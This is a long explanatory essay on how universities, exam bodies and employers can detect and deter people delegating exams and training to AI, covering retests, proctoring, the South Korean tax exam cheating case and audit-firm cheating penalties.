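When work is flagged, the obvious next step is to ask the person about it. A marker might ask a student why she chose a source, or ask her to redo one step of a calculation. Karr and colleagues recommend considering her explanation along with drafts, revision histories and any AI use she disclosed. Turnitin's head of AI told Times Higher Education that a flag should lead to a conversation.

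Nobody seems to have measured well how accurate these conversations are. Suppose 70% of people who delegated their work can't explain it, and 10% of people who did their own work can't either, because they are nervous or have forgotten it. Of the 185 people the trained markers flagged, 45 delegators and 12 innocent people would then fail the conversation. The share of suspicions that are right would rise from 35% to 79%, but about one in five of those who fail would still be innocent. Of the 128 who pass, 20 would have delegated.

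A conversation also tests what someone knows now, which may not be what the accusation is about. The experienced aircraft worker could answer every question about a safety course that her agent took for her, while a colleague who took it himself six months ago might remember little of it. For a course meant to certify attention, it is better to hold the conversation within days of the course and ask about details found only in that version. Even then, someone who delegated the course may be able to answer from a summary.

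Conversations feel less like accusations when they are routine. If a university talks to a random 5% of students as well as those it has flagged, an invitation no longer implies guilt. The random group also gives a real figure for how often ordinary students stumble, to replace the invented 10% above.

### What a flag justifies

A flag usually justifies a closer look or a repeat of the task under supervision. At the earlier cost of $50 per person, retesting all 185 flagged people would cost $9,250, against $50,000 for supervising all 1,000, though it would miss the 14 delegators who weren't flagged. When the record is meant to certify competence, a retest measures that competence directly, so the organisation doesn't have to prove who completed the original task. An innocent person loses an hour, but her reputation isn't harmed. The manufacturer could reasonably keep a flagged worker off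 dangerous tasks until the retest, as long as it keeps paying her and doesn't tell her colleagues about the flag.

Punishment needs much stronger evidence. Suppose a university wants to be 95% sure that a student delegated her work before it expels her, and the base rate of delegation is 7.9%. The evidence must then be about 220 times as likely to appear when a student delegated as when she didn't. Trained markers flag 82% of delegated work and 13% of other work, a ratio of only about six. The ratio for ICML's pairs of phrases is well above 220. The ratio for a pattern in mouse movements might be too, but nobody can tell without a false-positive rate measured on similar people doing the same task.

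Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, but they often aren't. Fast completion, few page views and little mouse movement could all come from a person hurrying through a course she finds easy. An investigator who treated these signs as independent would become far too confident.

The accused person first needs to know exactly what she is accused of doing and which rule it would break. "You used AI" is too vague if the course allows AI for checking grammar. She should see the evidence, including the logs and the check's error rate, early enough to prepare a reply. If a vendor won't disclose an error rate, the organisation shouldn't base a penalty on that vendor's product.

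She also needs a real chance to explain. Drafts and version history can help clear her, but their absence proves little, because many people never save drafts. An interpreter or companion may make a large difference to someone arguing in a second language or with a disability. Someone other than the person who raised the suspicion should decide the case, and should know roughly how often such suspicions are wrong. She should also be able to appeal to somebody new.

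Marcello says that a formal case at her university can take up to a year, and her student needed only that course to graduate. Long delays tempt instructors to settle cases privately, which leaves honest students without the protections of a formal hearing. A quick supervised retest would have been better for both sides, and the university could have kept the formal process for cases where it meant to punish someone.

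## Redesigning exams so that the person must take part

An exam body that looks for signs of delegation in finished work will miss some cases and suspect some innocent people. It can avoid many of these errors by setting an exam that candidates have to attend. Supervision can confirm that the person named on the result took the exam and had no forbidden help. Some kinds of exam also show whether candidates understand their own answers.

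The main formats are a written exam in a test centre, an oral exam, observed practice (an assessor watches the candidate do the work itself) and remote proctoring (a person or program watches the candidate at home through a webcam and records the candidate's screen).

| Format | What it confirms | How it fails | Staff cost per candidate | Whom it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam in a test centre | Identity, and absence of help if staff can find hidden devices | Hidden cameras and earpieces, stand-ins with false papers | $4 | People who live far away or can't sit through a long exam |
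| Oral exam | Identity, understanding | Too few questions, examiners who disagree, hidden earpieces | $40 | Very anxious people, people with speech or hearing impairments |
| Observed practice | Identity, ability to do the job | Lenient assessors, easy cases | $60 | People with no employer or placement |
| Remote proctoring | Identity, and absence of help only within the camera's view | Devices and people outside that view | $15 | People without a private room or a good connection |

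The costs are illustrative and assume that staff are paid $40 an hour, with one invigilator for 30 candidates in a three-hour written exam, two examiners for each half-hour oral, one assessor for 90 minutes of practice, and one remote proctor watching eight people for three hours. They leave out rooms, software, travel and marking. Including marking would narrow the gap between written and oral exams somewhat, since a script that takes 20 minutes to mark adds $13 to the written exam, while oral examiners can agree on a mark straight away.

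### The South Korean tax accountant exam

In 2026 a 34-year-old man surnamed Han got the top score in South Korea's tax accountant exam, which he took in person, and later confessed to cheating with AI. According to The Korea Times' *Court rejects arrest warrant for top scorer in tax accountant exam cheating* (2026), he photographed the questions with a miniature camera inside a correction tape dispenser. When he pressed a button on a modified calculator, his smartphone sent the images to a laptop at his home, where generative AI worked out the answers. The answers then appeared on a tiny screen he had brought into the exam.

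According to *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026), Han got 159 of 160 questions right in the first stage in April. The four proctors who supervised him over the two stages reported nothing suspicious, and the agency that runs the exam at first said it had found no concrete evidence of cheating. People became suspicious because Han posted his scores in an online forum for tax accountants and explained how he had passed by studying alone. He has also admitted using the method in the first stage of the exam for certified public accountants. On 3 December a court refused to issue a warrant for his arrest, saying he was unlikely to flee or destroy evidence.

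The proctors could confirm that Han was in the room, but not that he was working alone. In the past he would have needed an accomplice who knew tax law and could answer 160 questions quickly. Jung asks whether anyone would have found out if Han's scores had been less conspicuous. Probably no one would have. A more careful candidate could have told the AI to get every sixth question wrong, and an exam body that investigates only near-perfect scores would not have investigated that candidate.

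Proctors sometimes catch people, as they did in May 2026 when they noticed two test-takers wearing AI glasses during a session of TOEIC, an English proficiency test (Park, 2026, *AI glasses used in TOEIC cheating case in Korea for 1st time*). A proctor who knows what such glasses look like can see them on a candidate's face, but Han's camera was inside an object that belongs on an exam desk. An exam body could remove that hiding place by supplying the stationery and calculators itself.

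Before South Korea's national college entrance exam in November, the government added 8,400 staff at 1,312 sites, including 1,800 who specialise in smart devices. The Korea Times' *PM announces package of measures to prevent cheating on college entrance exam* (2026) also reports that merely possessing a banned device counted as cheating, and that cheats could be barred from the exam for ten years. The government also planned to block Wi-Fi and to send an emergency alert so that hidden phones would sound. But a phone can use the mobile network instead of Wi-Fi, and it may stay silent if its alerts are turned off. A small enough AI model could also run on the phone without any connection. The rule on possession seems the most useful of these measures, because a proctor who finds a camera doesn't have to prove what it was for.

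A Seoul court issued an arrest warrant on 2 December for someone accused of using banned devices in a university's entrance exam, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul court issues arrest warrant for test-taker over AI-aided cheating* (2026).

### Princeton brings back proctors

Some universities have had even less supervision than the Korean exam. Princeton had held exams without proctors since 1893, relying on an Honor Code under which students report one another. On 11 May 2026 its faculty voted, with one vote against, to proctor every in-class exam from 1 July. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) summarises the proposal's reasoning that AI had made cheating easier and that devices were now so small that other students had trouble seeing them. Students also feared that someone would publish their personal details if they reported a classmate,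 according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*.

A Princeton sociologist says in AACRAO's *Princeton introduces proctoring, changing century-old honor code* that much of the demand for proctoring came from students who thought there was too much cheating. But in a survey of 806 students, 50.1% favoured proctoring and 44.9% opposed it. Several alumni wrote to the university's magazine in dismay, and one argued that the change amounts to expecting students to lie when they sign the honour pledge.

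Under Princeton's new rules, proctors write down what they see during the exam and report it to the student Honor Committee, but don't interfere. An instructor has more time to look around than a student taking the exam, and less to fear from reporting someone. But an instructor may also miss a tiny camera, and won't search anyone for one because proctors can't interfere. The change will probably do more to stop students from using phones under the desk than to stop anyone as well prepared as Han.

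Stanford made a milder change, which allows instructors to use proctors but doesn't require them to. Its Faculty Senate approved the change unanimously in April after a pilot, Stanford University (2026) reported, and it took effect across the university on 1 September.

### Remote proctoring

Remote proctoring is harder to do well because the candidate controls the room, including where the camera stands and what lies outside its view. In October 2025, students at Yonsei University in Seoul took an online midterm with webcams that had to show their faces, hands and screens throughout. Hundreds have since admitted cheating. Some had changed the camera angle or switched between open programs, according to Times Higher Education's *Mass cheating case exposes South Korea’s assessment crisis* (2025). The course was about language processing and ChatGPT, so the students probably knew better than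 most what AI could do for them. The recordings did help the university afterwards, because they showed many of the attempts to cheat.

Published evidence on remote proctoring is thin. *Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which students scored lower in remotely proctored exams than in unsupervised online ones. Researchers have taken this to mean that proctoring deters cheating, but it could also mean that honest students do worse when they are watched at home. The lower scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Dawson and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring is good at detecting cheats, and they cite two studies suggesting that it isn't. If proctoring works mostly by making candidates afraid of being caught, its effect should fade as they learn how rarely it catches anyone.

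Two large exam bodies have largely given up on remote exams. One is the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accountancy body that began offering them during the pandemic. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, now believes that online safeguards can't keep up with cheating methods, particularly those involving AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. Since March 2026 ACCA has held its scheduled exams in test centres, except in countries where it has no centre. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* lists one qualification, a diploma in sustainability, that everyone can still take remotely.

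Candidates in countries without an exam centre still take remote exams, the kind ACCA trusts least. ACCA cancels the result of anyone who takes a remote exam in a different country from the one they booked, which should discourage people from travelling to find an easier exam.

PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reported that some ACCA students planned to watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026. They won't learn much from the overall rate, because ACCA says the vast majority of its students were already using centres. If 10% had tested remotely and their pass rate dropped from 60% to 40%, the overall rate would fall by only two percentage points. ACCA could learn more by tracking the results of people who used to test at home, although a long journey on exam day might also lower their scores.

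The Law School Admission Council introduced a remote version of the LSAT, the US law school admission test, during the pandemic. In August 2026 it went back to requiring most people to test in person. According to LawHub's *Upcoming Changes to the LSAT Process*, the change applies to the multiple-choice section and is meant to protect the test's security and integrity. Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* lists limited exceptions for people who live far from a centre and for some medical or disability-related needs.

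About 40% of people took the LSAT remotely, but they accounted for a majority of "score holds", according to council figures in Tipping the Scales' *Remote LSAT Ending Due to Cheating Concerns* (2026). The council holds a score when it needs to investigate before releasing it. If remote test-takers had just over half of the holds, they were about 1.5 times as likely to have a score held as people in a centre. This is consistent with more cheating on the remote test, but it isn't enough to tell how much, because holds also cover technical problems, which are probably more common at home.

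### Oral exams and observed practice

In an oral exam, a candidate has to respond to questions she hasn't seen, and the examiner can ask why. This makes it harder to hide that someone else wrote the essay under discussion. An oral exam held over a video call is much weaker evidence of what she knows, because an AI that can hear the examiner can put a reply on her screen for her to read out naturally. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* counts orals held by web conference as unsecured, along with online quizzes and take-home assignments.

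Even in person, an oral covers few questions, and another examiner might have asked different ones or marked the answers more harshly. An exam's reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between candidates rather than from luck of this kind. If one oral has reliability R, the average of k separate and equally good orals has a reliability of:

**kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)**

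If R is 0.5, half the variation in marks is luck. Two orals then give a reliability of 0.67, and four give 0.8. Adding a second examiner to an oral usually helps less than holding another oral, because both examiners hear the same lucky or unlucky questions. A university can estimate its own R by having two examiners question the same 50 students separately and correlating the two sets of marks.

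Making oral exams reliable takes a lot of staff time. For a class of 500, one round of half-hour orals with two examiners takes 500 staff hours, and four rounds with one examiner take 1,000. A university can reduce this by using the oral only to decide whether a student understands the work she handed in, which requires less precision than ranking 500 people. Ten-minute conversations with one examiner would take about 83 staff hours for the same class.

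An AI examiner could remove most of the remaining cost and ask everyone equally hard questions. Candidates would still need supervision, because at home they could use a second AI to answer the examiner's questions. One member of staff could watch 30 candidates in booths at a test centre. Before relying on the AI's marks, the exam body should have human examiners mark recordings of the same conversations, and should check whether the AI gives harsher marks to people with particular accents or speech impairments. It should also let candidates appeal to a human examiner.

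Observed practice suits skills that people can't show on paper. *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, from the University of Sydney, includes clinical exams, supervised placements and live demonstrations of laboratory skills among its secure formats. An agent can't put in a patient's drip, so the candidate must do that herself, though an agent could still tell her what to do next through an earpiece. The larger risk is probably the assessor, because a supervisor who works with the candidate every day may not want to fail her, especially if the ward is short of staff. An assessor from another site would help. Choosing the cases at random would also help, because a candidate who sees only one easy patient hasn't shown much.

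### A few supervised assessments and many open ones

A university can't afford to supervise every assessment. In 2024, University of Sydney students made over 2.2 million submissions for about 30,000 assessments, while the university's exams and in-semester tests had about 287,000 sittings. At the earlier illustrative cost of $50 each, supervising 2.2 million pieces of work would cost $110 million a year, while supervising only the exams and tests would cost about $14 million.

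Sydney therefore divides its assessments into two "lanes". Secure assessments certify what a student can do. They take place in person, and the examiner decides whether students may use AI. Open assessments are meant to help students learn. Teachers can't ban or restrict AI in them, because the university believes it could not enforce such a rule. Secure assessments come at a few important points in a degree, such as the end of each year, and cover the aims of the whole programme rather than those of every unit. A student who lets an agent do her open assessments may pass them, but should then fail the secure ones.

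Other Australian universities have similar systems. The University of New England has divided its tasks into "assurance tasks" and "learning tasks" since the first trimester of 2026. At UNSW in Sydney, each learning outcome of a programme needs at least one secure assessment, and a student who fails an outcome's only secure assessment fails the course, according to UNSW's *Assessment and Progression Policy Information Sheet*.

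Dawson and colleagues provide much of the reasoning behind such systems. They argue that universities should care about cheating mainly because it damages validity, meaning that a result reflects what the student can actually do. On this view, a university that finds that a student outsourced an essay should give her no credit for it, because it has learned nothing about her ability. Withholding credit is ordinary assessment and doesn't require judging her character, though the university may add sanctions if she keeps outsourcing her work. Dawson and colleagues also think that institutions shouldn't set rules that students are likely to break, since examiners will then judge the work on the false assumption that everyone followed them.

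Their approach also accounts for the harm that security measures do. If remote proctoring stops some cheats but prevents some disabled students from showing what they know, it makes results more accurate for the first group and less accurate for the second. A university won't notice the loss of accuracy for disabled students if it counts only the cheats it catches.

The argument works best where everyone who reaches the standard can pass. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that validity is harder to apply where candidates compete. Law schools have limited places, so an applicant who cheats on the LSAT may take a place from someone honest. Giving the cheat no credit does not undo the harm if the honest applicant has already gone elsewhere. Fairness, which Dawson and colleagues play down, matters a great deal in such exams.

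Critics of the two lanes mostly object to the open one. *The two-lane road to hell is paved with good intentions* (2025) points out that universities sometimes can't detect ghostwriting either, yet it would be absurd to permit it. It argues for a middle lane, in which students may use AI within limits. Sydney replies that its graduates will need to use AI well, whereas it doesn't want them to be good at collusion or plagiarism. That explains why Sydney doesn't want to ban AI entirely, but it doesn't answer the objection. A student who has an agent do her whole assignment isn't learning to use AI well, and a limit might persuade some students not to do that.

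A middle lane seems reasonable for teaching, because some students will follow a rule that nobody can enforce, but not for certifying, because the examiner can't tell which students followed it. HERDSA's *‘Don’t be sorry, just declare it’* describes a compromise that keeps the essay but relies partly on in-person assessment to confirm what the student has learned.

The weight given to open work is a more serious problem. Sydney suggests that teachers will probably want to give open assessments more weight, because students put more effort into work that earns more marks. But if open work makes up 70% of a student's grade, an employer who reads the grade learns mainly how well the student or her agent did on unsupervised tasks. Sydney mentions a better option that some of its disciplines are considering, in which only secure assessments would be graded and open work would be pass or fail.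 Students might also have to pass every secure assessment.

Relying on a few compulsory assessments makes each mistake more serious. Suppose a degree has eight, and a competent student has a 5% chance of failing each one through illness or bad luck. With one attempt at each, she has a 34% chance of failing at least one. A second attempt at each cuts this to 2%, if her luck is independent each time. The second attempt also helps students who haven't learned the material, but not much. Someone with a 20% chance of passing an assessment has a 36% chance with two attempts, and would have to pass all eight.

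### Objections to supervised exams

According to PQ Magazine, ACCA students complained that Northern Ireland has only one test centre and Devon and Cornwall have none, and one student described a 280-mile round trip. The complaint is fair, and the travel is hardest for people with children, little money or no car. Exceptions to in-person testing help, but exam bodies need to keep them narrow because each one leaves a weaker exam that cheats have a reason to choose. Exam bodies could also hire rooms in local colleges or libraries and pay someone there to check identity and supervise. A programme with four supervised assessments in total requires far fewer journeys than one with an exam in every unit.

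ACCA supports disabled candidates in its centres, while some people with medical or disability-related needs can take the LSAT at home. Testing in a centre is more secure, and employers usually trust the result more, but someone who can't leave home needs a remote exam or a visiting examiner. Device bans also need care. Sydney notes that companies are already building AI into glasses and hearing aids, and a proctor can't simply take these away from people who need them. The exam body could check such devices before exam day or lend the candidate a hearing device that doesn't connect to anything.

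Anxiety is harder to fix. A nervous candidate may know the material and still freeze, so the result understates their competence, just as cheating overstates it. Sydney recommends practice and more than one attempt, and suggests starting with a discussion before students face a final exam. A choice between an oral and a written exam might help, if the exam body can show that both are equally hard. Where the job involves pressure, as for a nurse in an emergency, the test should include some of that stress.

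The best objection to exam halls is that they test a narrow set of skills. A three-hour written exam doesn't show whether someone can plan a six-month project, revise a report after criticism or work in a team. Dawson and colleagues note that a take-home task can be much more like real work than a high-security multiple-choice exam. But supervised exams can also test a wider range of skills. A student can spend months on a project with any tools she likes and then answer questions about it in person. Sydney also gives the example of an architecture student who uses AI to develop ideas during a supervised meeting with a mock client. The examiner watches her use the AI and can ask why she rejected its first suggestion.

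### Retesting a random sample

An exam body that can't afford to supervise everyone can let people take the exam at home and then retest some of them in person. ACCA could do this in the countries where it has no centre, for example by sending an examiner once a year.

Call a certificate hollow if its holder got it by delegating and lacks the competence it certifies. Suppose 5% of certificates are hollow, and a retest exposes every hollow one it meets. Each random retest then has a 95% chance of finding nothing, and n retests all find nothing with probability 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 59:

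**1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95**

So 59 retests have a 95% chance of finding at least one hollow certificate. At $50 each they cost $2,950, compared with $50,000 to supervise 1,000 people. The same 59 retests are about as informative for 100,000 certificates as for 1,000.

Retests are not perfect, because some people who delegated will pass anyway through luck. If a retest exposes a hollow certificate with probability s, each one finds something with probability 0.05s, and the exam body needs more of them:

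| Share of certificates that are hollow | Retests needed if each exposes every hollow certificate | If it exposes 80% | If it exposes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |

If all 59 people pass a perfect retest, the exam body can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its certificates are hollow. If the retest exposes only 80% of hollow certificates, that limit rises to about 6%. But the sample is much worse at finding the people who hold them. If 50 of 1,000 certificates were hollow, 59 retests would find about three.

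Forgetting is a bigger problem than luck. Suppose 10% of honest certificate holders would fail a retest because they have forgotten material in the year since the exam. Among 59 honest people, the chance of at least one failure is then 99.8%, so a single failure no longer shows that anyone delegated. If 5% of holders delegated the exam and 80% of them fail the retest, 13.5% of everyone retested will fail, but only about 30% of those who fail will have delegated.

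The exam body can correct for this by also retesting people who originally passed under supervision, equally long ago. They have had the same time to forget. If they fail at rate g and the home group fails at rate F, the share of hollow certificates in the home group is:

**(F − g) / (s − g)**

With the figures above, this is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. But the exam body would need about 650 people in each group to get a margin of error as small as the 3.5-point gap, and about 1,300 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The figure of 59 holds only when honest people almost never fail, so it is better to retest within a few weeks, on central material that competent people rarely forget.

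Letting people revise and try again also helps. Suppose that 80% of the honest people who fail the first retest pass a second one two weeks later, but only 30% of the delegators who fail do. Of 1,000 people retested, 19 honest holders and 28 delegators would fail both times, so delegators would make up 60% of those still failing, compared with 30% of those who failed the first retest. Twelve delegators would pass the second retest, probably because they had learned the material by then. An exam body that only wants its certificates to be accurate should be able to accept this.

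Retests can also deter people from delegating in the first place. For someone who considers only her own interests, delegation stops being worthwhile when:

**chance of a retest × chance that it exposes her × cost of exposure > what delegating saves**

Suppose a candidate saves 40 hours of study by delegating, losing the certificate would be as bad for her as 400 hours of work, and a retest would expose her 80% of the time. A 12.5% chance of a retest is then enough to remove the gain. Retesting 3% of certificate holders every year would give each of them a 14% chance of a retest over five years. But if the only penalty for being caught were having to do the 40 hours of study, even a guaranteed retest wouldn't deter her.

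A penalty large enough to deter delegation also does real harm to honest people who have forgotten the material. If 50 of 1,000 certificate holders had delegated their exam, retesting 12.5% of all holders would expose five delegators and fail about 12 honest people. The exam body should therefore withdraw a certificate only after a second failure, and add further punishment only if it has separate evidence of delegation. Allowing a second attempt lowers the chance of exposing a retested delegator to 56%, so the retest rate would have to rise to about 18% to keep the same deterrent effect.

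This calculation assumes that people know the retest rate and weigh it sensibly, so the exam body should at least announce the rate. Retests work better for certificates where cheating saves weeks of study than for those where it saves years. Han said that not knowing how long it would take to qualify had made him extremely anxious, and a modest chance of a retest may do little to deter someone in that position. Exams like his need close supervision for everyone. If the exam body adds retests, it should search candidates and supply the equipment, because someone who smuggled a camera past four proctors the first time could do it again.

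## Running workplace training that can be relied on

Few employers can supervise everyone in person for every course, so most workplace training will probably stay online and unsupervised. The fullest public record of how such training goes wrong comes from the large accounting firms, whose auditors vouch for other companies' accounts and must keep passing tests on accounting and ethics. When auditors cheated on those tests, regulators investigated and published detailed findings. Most of the cheating consisted of colleagues sharing answers, but the firms' mistakes in running their training would matter just as much if employees had AI agents take the tests.

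### What regulators punished

In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sanctioned KPMG's American firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes auditors emailing pictures of their exam answers to colleagues, and partners asking their own subordinates for answers. Until late 2015 the link to each exam contained its pass mark, and some auditors lowered the mark by editing the link. Some of them passed with less than a quarter of the questions right. A few of the exams belonged to training that the SEC had ordered after finding fault with an earlier KPMG audit. When KPMG sent a questionnaire about the cheating, one partner denied taking part, although he had received answers seven times and sent them three times within eight months.

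KPMG's $50 million penalty covered more than the exams. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), senior staff had also obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, and had revised the paperwork for some of them.

Ernst & Young (EY) paid a $100 million penalty in 2022, the SEC's largest ever against an audit firm (SEC, *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty*, 2022). The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022) found that 49 EY auditors had sent or received answer keys to an ethics exam for accountants between 2017 and 2021, and that hundreds more had cheated on continuing education courses. EY had known about the problem for years, because more than 200 auditors had earlier used a software flaw to pass courses without enough correct answers. It responded with prominent warnings but added no new controls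 to detect cheating. After the head of the US firm reminded everyone in June 2019 that sharing answers was highly unethical, 91 auditors asked for, used or shared answer keys.

On the day of that reminder, the SEC asked EY whether it had received complaints about cheating. That same day, an employee reported that a colleague had emailed answers to the ethics exam. EY replied the next day without mentioning the report, which gave the impression that the firm had no current problem. Senior EY lawyers knew about the report by 21 June, but the firm never corrected its reply. The SEC learned the truth from another regulator almost nine months later.

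That other regulator was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. In April 2024 it fined KPMG Netherlands $25 million, its largest fine up to then. Ho's *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating* (2024) reports that more than 500 people at the firm had cheated on exams over five years. According to the PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024), the head of the audit practice had subordinates sit with him while he took tests. The chairman of the supervisory board once left for a meeting halfway through a test, and a staff member finished it for him.

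KPMG Netherlands told the PCAOB in March 2022 that there were "no indications" of answer sharing at the firm, but it had not looked for any. Both men sat on the boards that received this statement for approval. The firm repeated versions of it until June 2023, when a whistleblower reported the head of audit.

| Firm | Cheating | Dealings with the regulator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG US, 2019 | Shared answers, lowered pass marks | Firm reported the cheating itself | $50 million, including for the stolen inspection lists |
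| EY US, 2022 | 49 people on ethics exams, hundreds on other courses | Misleading reply, never corrected | $100 million |
| KPMG Netherlands, 2024 | More than 500 people | False denials for over a year | $25 million |
| Deloitte, PwC and EY Netherlands, 2025 | Hundreds of people at each firm | Credit for "extraordinary cooperation" | $3 million, $3 million and $2.5 million |

The last row is the most informative because hundreds of people shared answers at each of the four Dutch firms over about five years. KPMG Netherlands paid eight to ten times as much as each of the others. The PCAOB (2025) said that the other three would have paid significantly more if they hadn't cooperated. We can't split any penalty into parts, and the cases differed in other ways, but misleading the regulator seems to have cost KPMG Netherlands much more than the cheating did.

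Weak controls were an offence in their own right. The PCAOB's standards require firms to have policies that give "reasonable assurance" that staff act with integrity and have the training their work needs, though firms don't have to guarantee that nobody cheats. KPMG Netherlands' learning platform recorded when people started and finished each test, but the firm used those records only to track completion. Many employers outside accounting do the same.

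Individuals paid too. The PCAOB (2024) fined the Dutch head of audit $150,000 and permanently barred him from working for any firm it registers.

### AI use at KPMG Australia

KPMG Australia found 28 cases of staff using AI in internal tests between July 2025 and February 2026, according to HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. The most senior person involved was a partner and registered company auditor taking a compulsory course about AI. The test was open-book, so the partner could consult the reference manual that the course materials recommended downloading. But the partner uploaded the manual to an AI tool to answer a question, which the firm's rules prohibited. KPMG detected this through monitoring the following month and fined the partner A$10,000, taken from future income. The partner also had to redo the test, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia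 fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026).

This is very different from handing a course to an agent, because the partner had opened the test, read at least one question and known where the answer was likely to be. If an agent had taken the course, the partner might not have known that there was a manual, and the training record would have been entirely false instead of slightly wrong. KPMG was still right to act, since an auditor who breaks a clear rule on a small matter gives clients some reason to worry about larger ones. But an employer that counts both kinds of case as "AI cheating" won't know how many of its records are worthless.

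The count of 28 is also hard to interpret. KPMG Australia runs more than 20,000 internal tests a year, or about 12,500 in seven and a half months. If people had used AI in only 2% of those tests, there would have been 250 cases, and the monitoring would have found about one in nine. Monitoring on a work computer can't detect someone photographing a question with a private phone. KPMG has also started blocking access to AI during tests. If courses opened only on company devices, blocking would probably work better against agents than against chatbots, because an employee could still photograph 20 questions for a chatbot but couldn't give an agent a link to the course. The company would also have to block its own agents from the training site.

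Self-reporting changed less than the publicity suggested. Australia's corporate regulator said that audit firms don't have to report such misconduct, because it is up to each partner to report themselves to their professional body. The partner did so, and the professional body opened an investigation. But a regulator that depends on cheats to report themselves will mostly hear about people who have already been caught. KPMG promised to make sure that staff meet their duty to self-report and to publish the number of AI cases with its annual results. KPMG Australia (2026) announced those results in August without giving the number, though another of its annual documents may include it.

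*U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* (Ho, 2021) reports that the PCAOB had already fined the firm $450,000 over cheating on internal tests. KPMG deserves credit for later looking for AI use and telling people what it found, which the Dutch firm had failed to do with shared answers.

### A rule for each course

Employers should say what help each course allows. KPMG Netherlands told staff to act with integrity, but until early 2021 its training didn't specifically tell them not to share answers. Many EY staff who didn't report colleagues for sharing answers said they hadn't realised it was cheating. Some were probably making excuses, since EY had warned staff in capital letters that it was, but a vague rule makes such excuses believable.

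One sentence at the start of the course and another before the test should be enough for the rules on AI use. For the aircraft manufacturer's safety course, the wording could be: "You may ask an AI to explain anything you don't understand, but you must watch the videos and answer the test questions yourself." For a course on finding information in a long manual, the employer might allow AI in the test too, and ask harder questions.

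KPMG Australia's rule was clear, but it allowed people to search a manual themselves and banned them from asking an AI to search it. An employer should make such a fine distinction only if it matters for the job.

EY's experience suggests that a rule alone won't do much. Many of its staff knew they were breaking the rules, and said they cheated because they had too much work or had repeatedly failed the exam. Employers can schedule paid time for the course and offer help after a second failure. At KPMG's American firm, auditors could be barred from audit work until they passed, and they understood that failing could reduce their pay. It makes sense to keep people off work they can't yet do safely, but cutting their pay as well adds to the incentive to cheat, especially for those who know least.

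### Measuring later performance

Employers should judge a course by how people perform afterwards, not by its completion rate. Under the 2024 version of the US Justice Department's guidance on judging compliance programmes, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, prosecutors can ask whether a company tested what employees had learned, what it did about those who failed, and whether the training affected behaviour or operations. These questions are not legal requirements, but a company under investigation would struggle to show an effect on behaviour or operations with a list of completed courses.

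The best measure is usually something the training was supposed to change. Three months after the safety course, for example, a supervisor from another line could watch a random sample of workers shut down a machine before cleaning it and record how many complete every step. Whether the course itself works is a separate question, but the manufacturer can get some evidence cheaply by giving a new course to half its sites first and comparing them with the rest.

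Comparing these observations with quiz scores can also reveal delegation. If workers who scored 100% used to perform better on the floor than those who scored 75%, and no longer do, the quiz has stopped measuring what workers know. Agents are one likely reason, though leaked answers or a badly rewritten quiz could have the same effect. The comparison won't work if nearly everyone gets full marks.

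People will also cheat on performance measures if enough depends on them. Inspectors had found faults in 23 of 50 KPMG audits in one year, and the firm badly wanted a better result, so its senior staff used the stolen inspection lists. The results improved substantially. A useful measure therefore has to be hard to predict, and the people being measured shouldn't choose which work gets checked. The measure also has to cover enough cases. KPMG's fault rate had risen from 34% to 46% in a year, but if each figure came from about 50 randomly chosen audits, chance could easily explain the increase.

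An employer should also retest some people in person. By the same calculation as for exam bodies, 59 retests are usually enough to detect a problem if one certificate holder in 20 doesn't know the material, provided people who completed the training honestly rarely fail. Ten minutes on the central points is enough for most courses. The sample has to include managers and executives, since the Dutch cases involved people at the top of the firm. Few junior staff would fail their own boss, so someone outside the person's reporting line should do the questioning.

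### Looking through the logs

An employer can search its existing records for people who passed with a score below the official pass mark. If the platforms at KPMG and EY stored the number of correct answers, this search would have exposed both the edited links and the software flaw. An employer can also search for people who finished a course in less time than its videos last. The manufacturer can also look for sessions that resemble its own test runs with agents, such as those in which each page was opened exactly when the timer ran out.

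Identical scores are weaker evidence than they look. Agents and well-prepared people both often get everything right, so 40 perfect scores show very little. Identical mistakes are more suspicious. Suppose a test has 20 questions with four options each, and two workers each get three wrong. If all questions are equally hard and all wrong options equally tempting, the chance that both make exactly the same three mistakes is:

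**1/1,140 × 1/27 ≈ 1 in 31,000**

If two workers get the same questions wrong and choose the same wrong options, that is a good reason to retest them but a bad reason to punish them, because such matches can happen by chance. On a 20-question test with four options per question, there are 1,140 ways to choose three questions and 27 ways to choose a wrong option for each, which makes 30,780 combinations. A group of 1,000 workers contains 499,500 pairs, so if everyone got three questions wrong, about 16 pairs would match by chance alone. Real tests also have one or two questions that almost everybody gets wrong, which makes innocent matches much more common.

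Completion times are easy to misread. Forty people may finish within the same ten minutes because they took the course together in a meeting room, or because it was due at five o'clock. The employer should tell staff which data it collects, and some countries require this by law.

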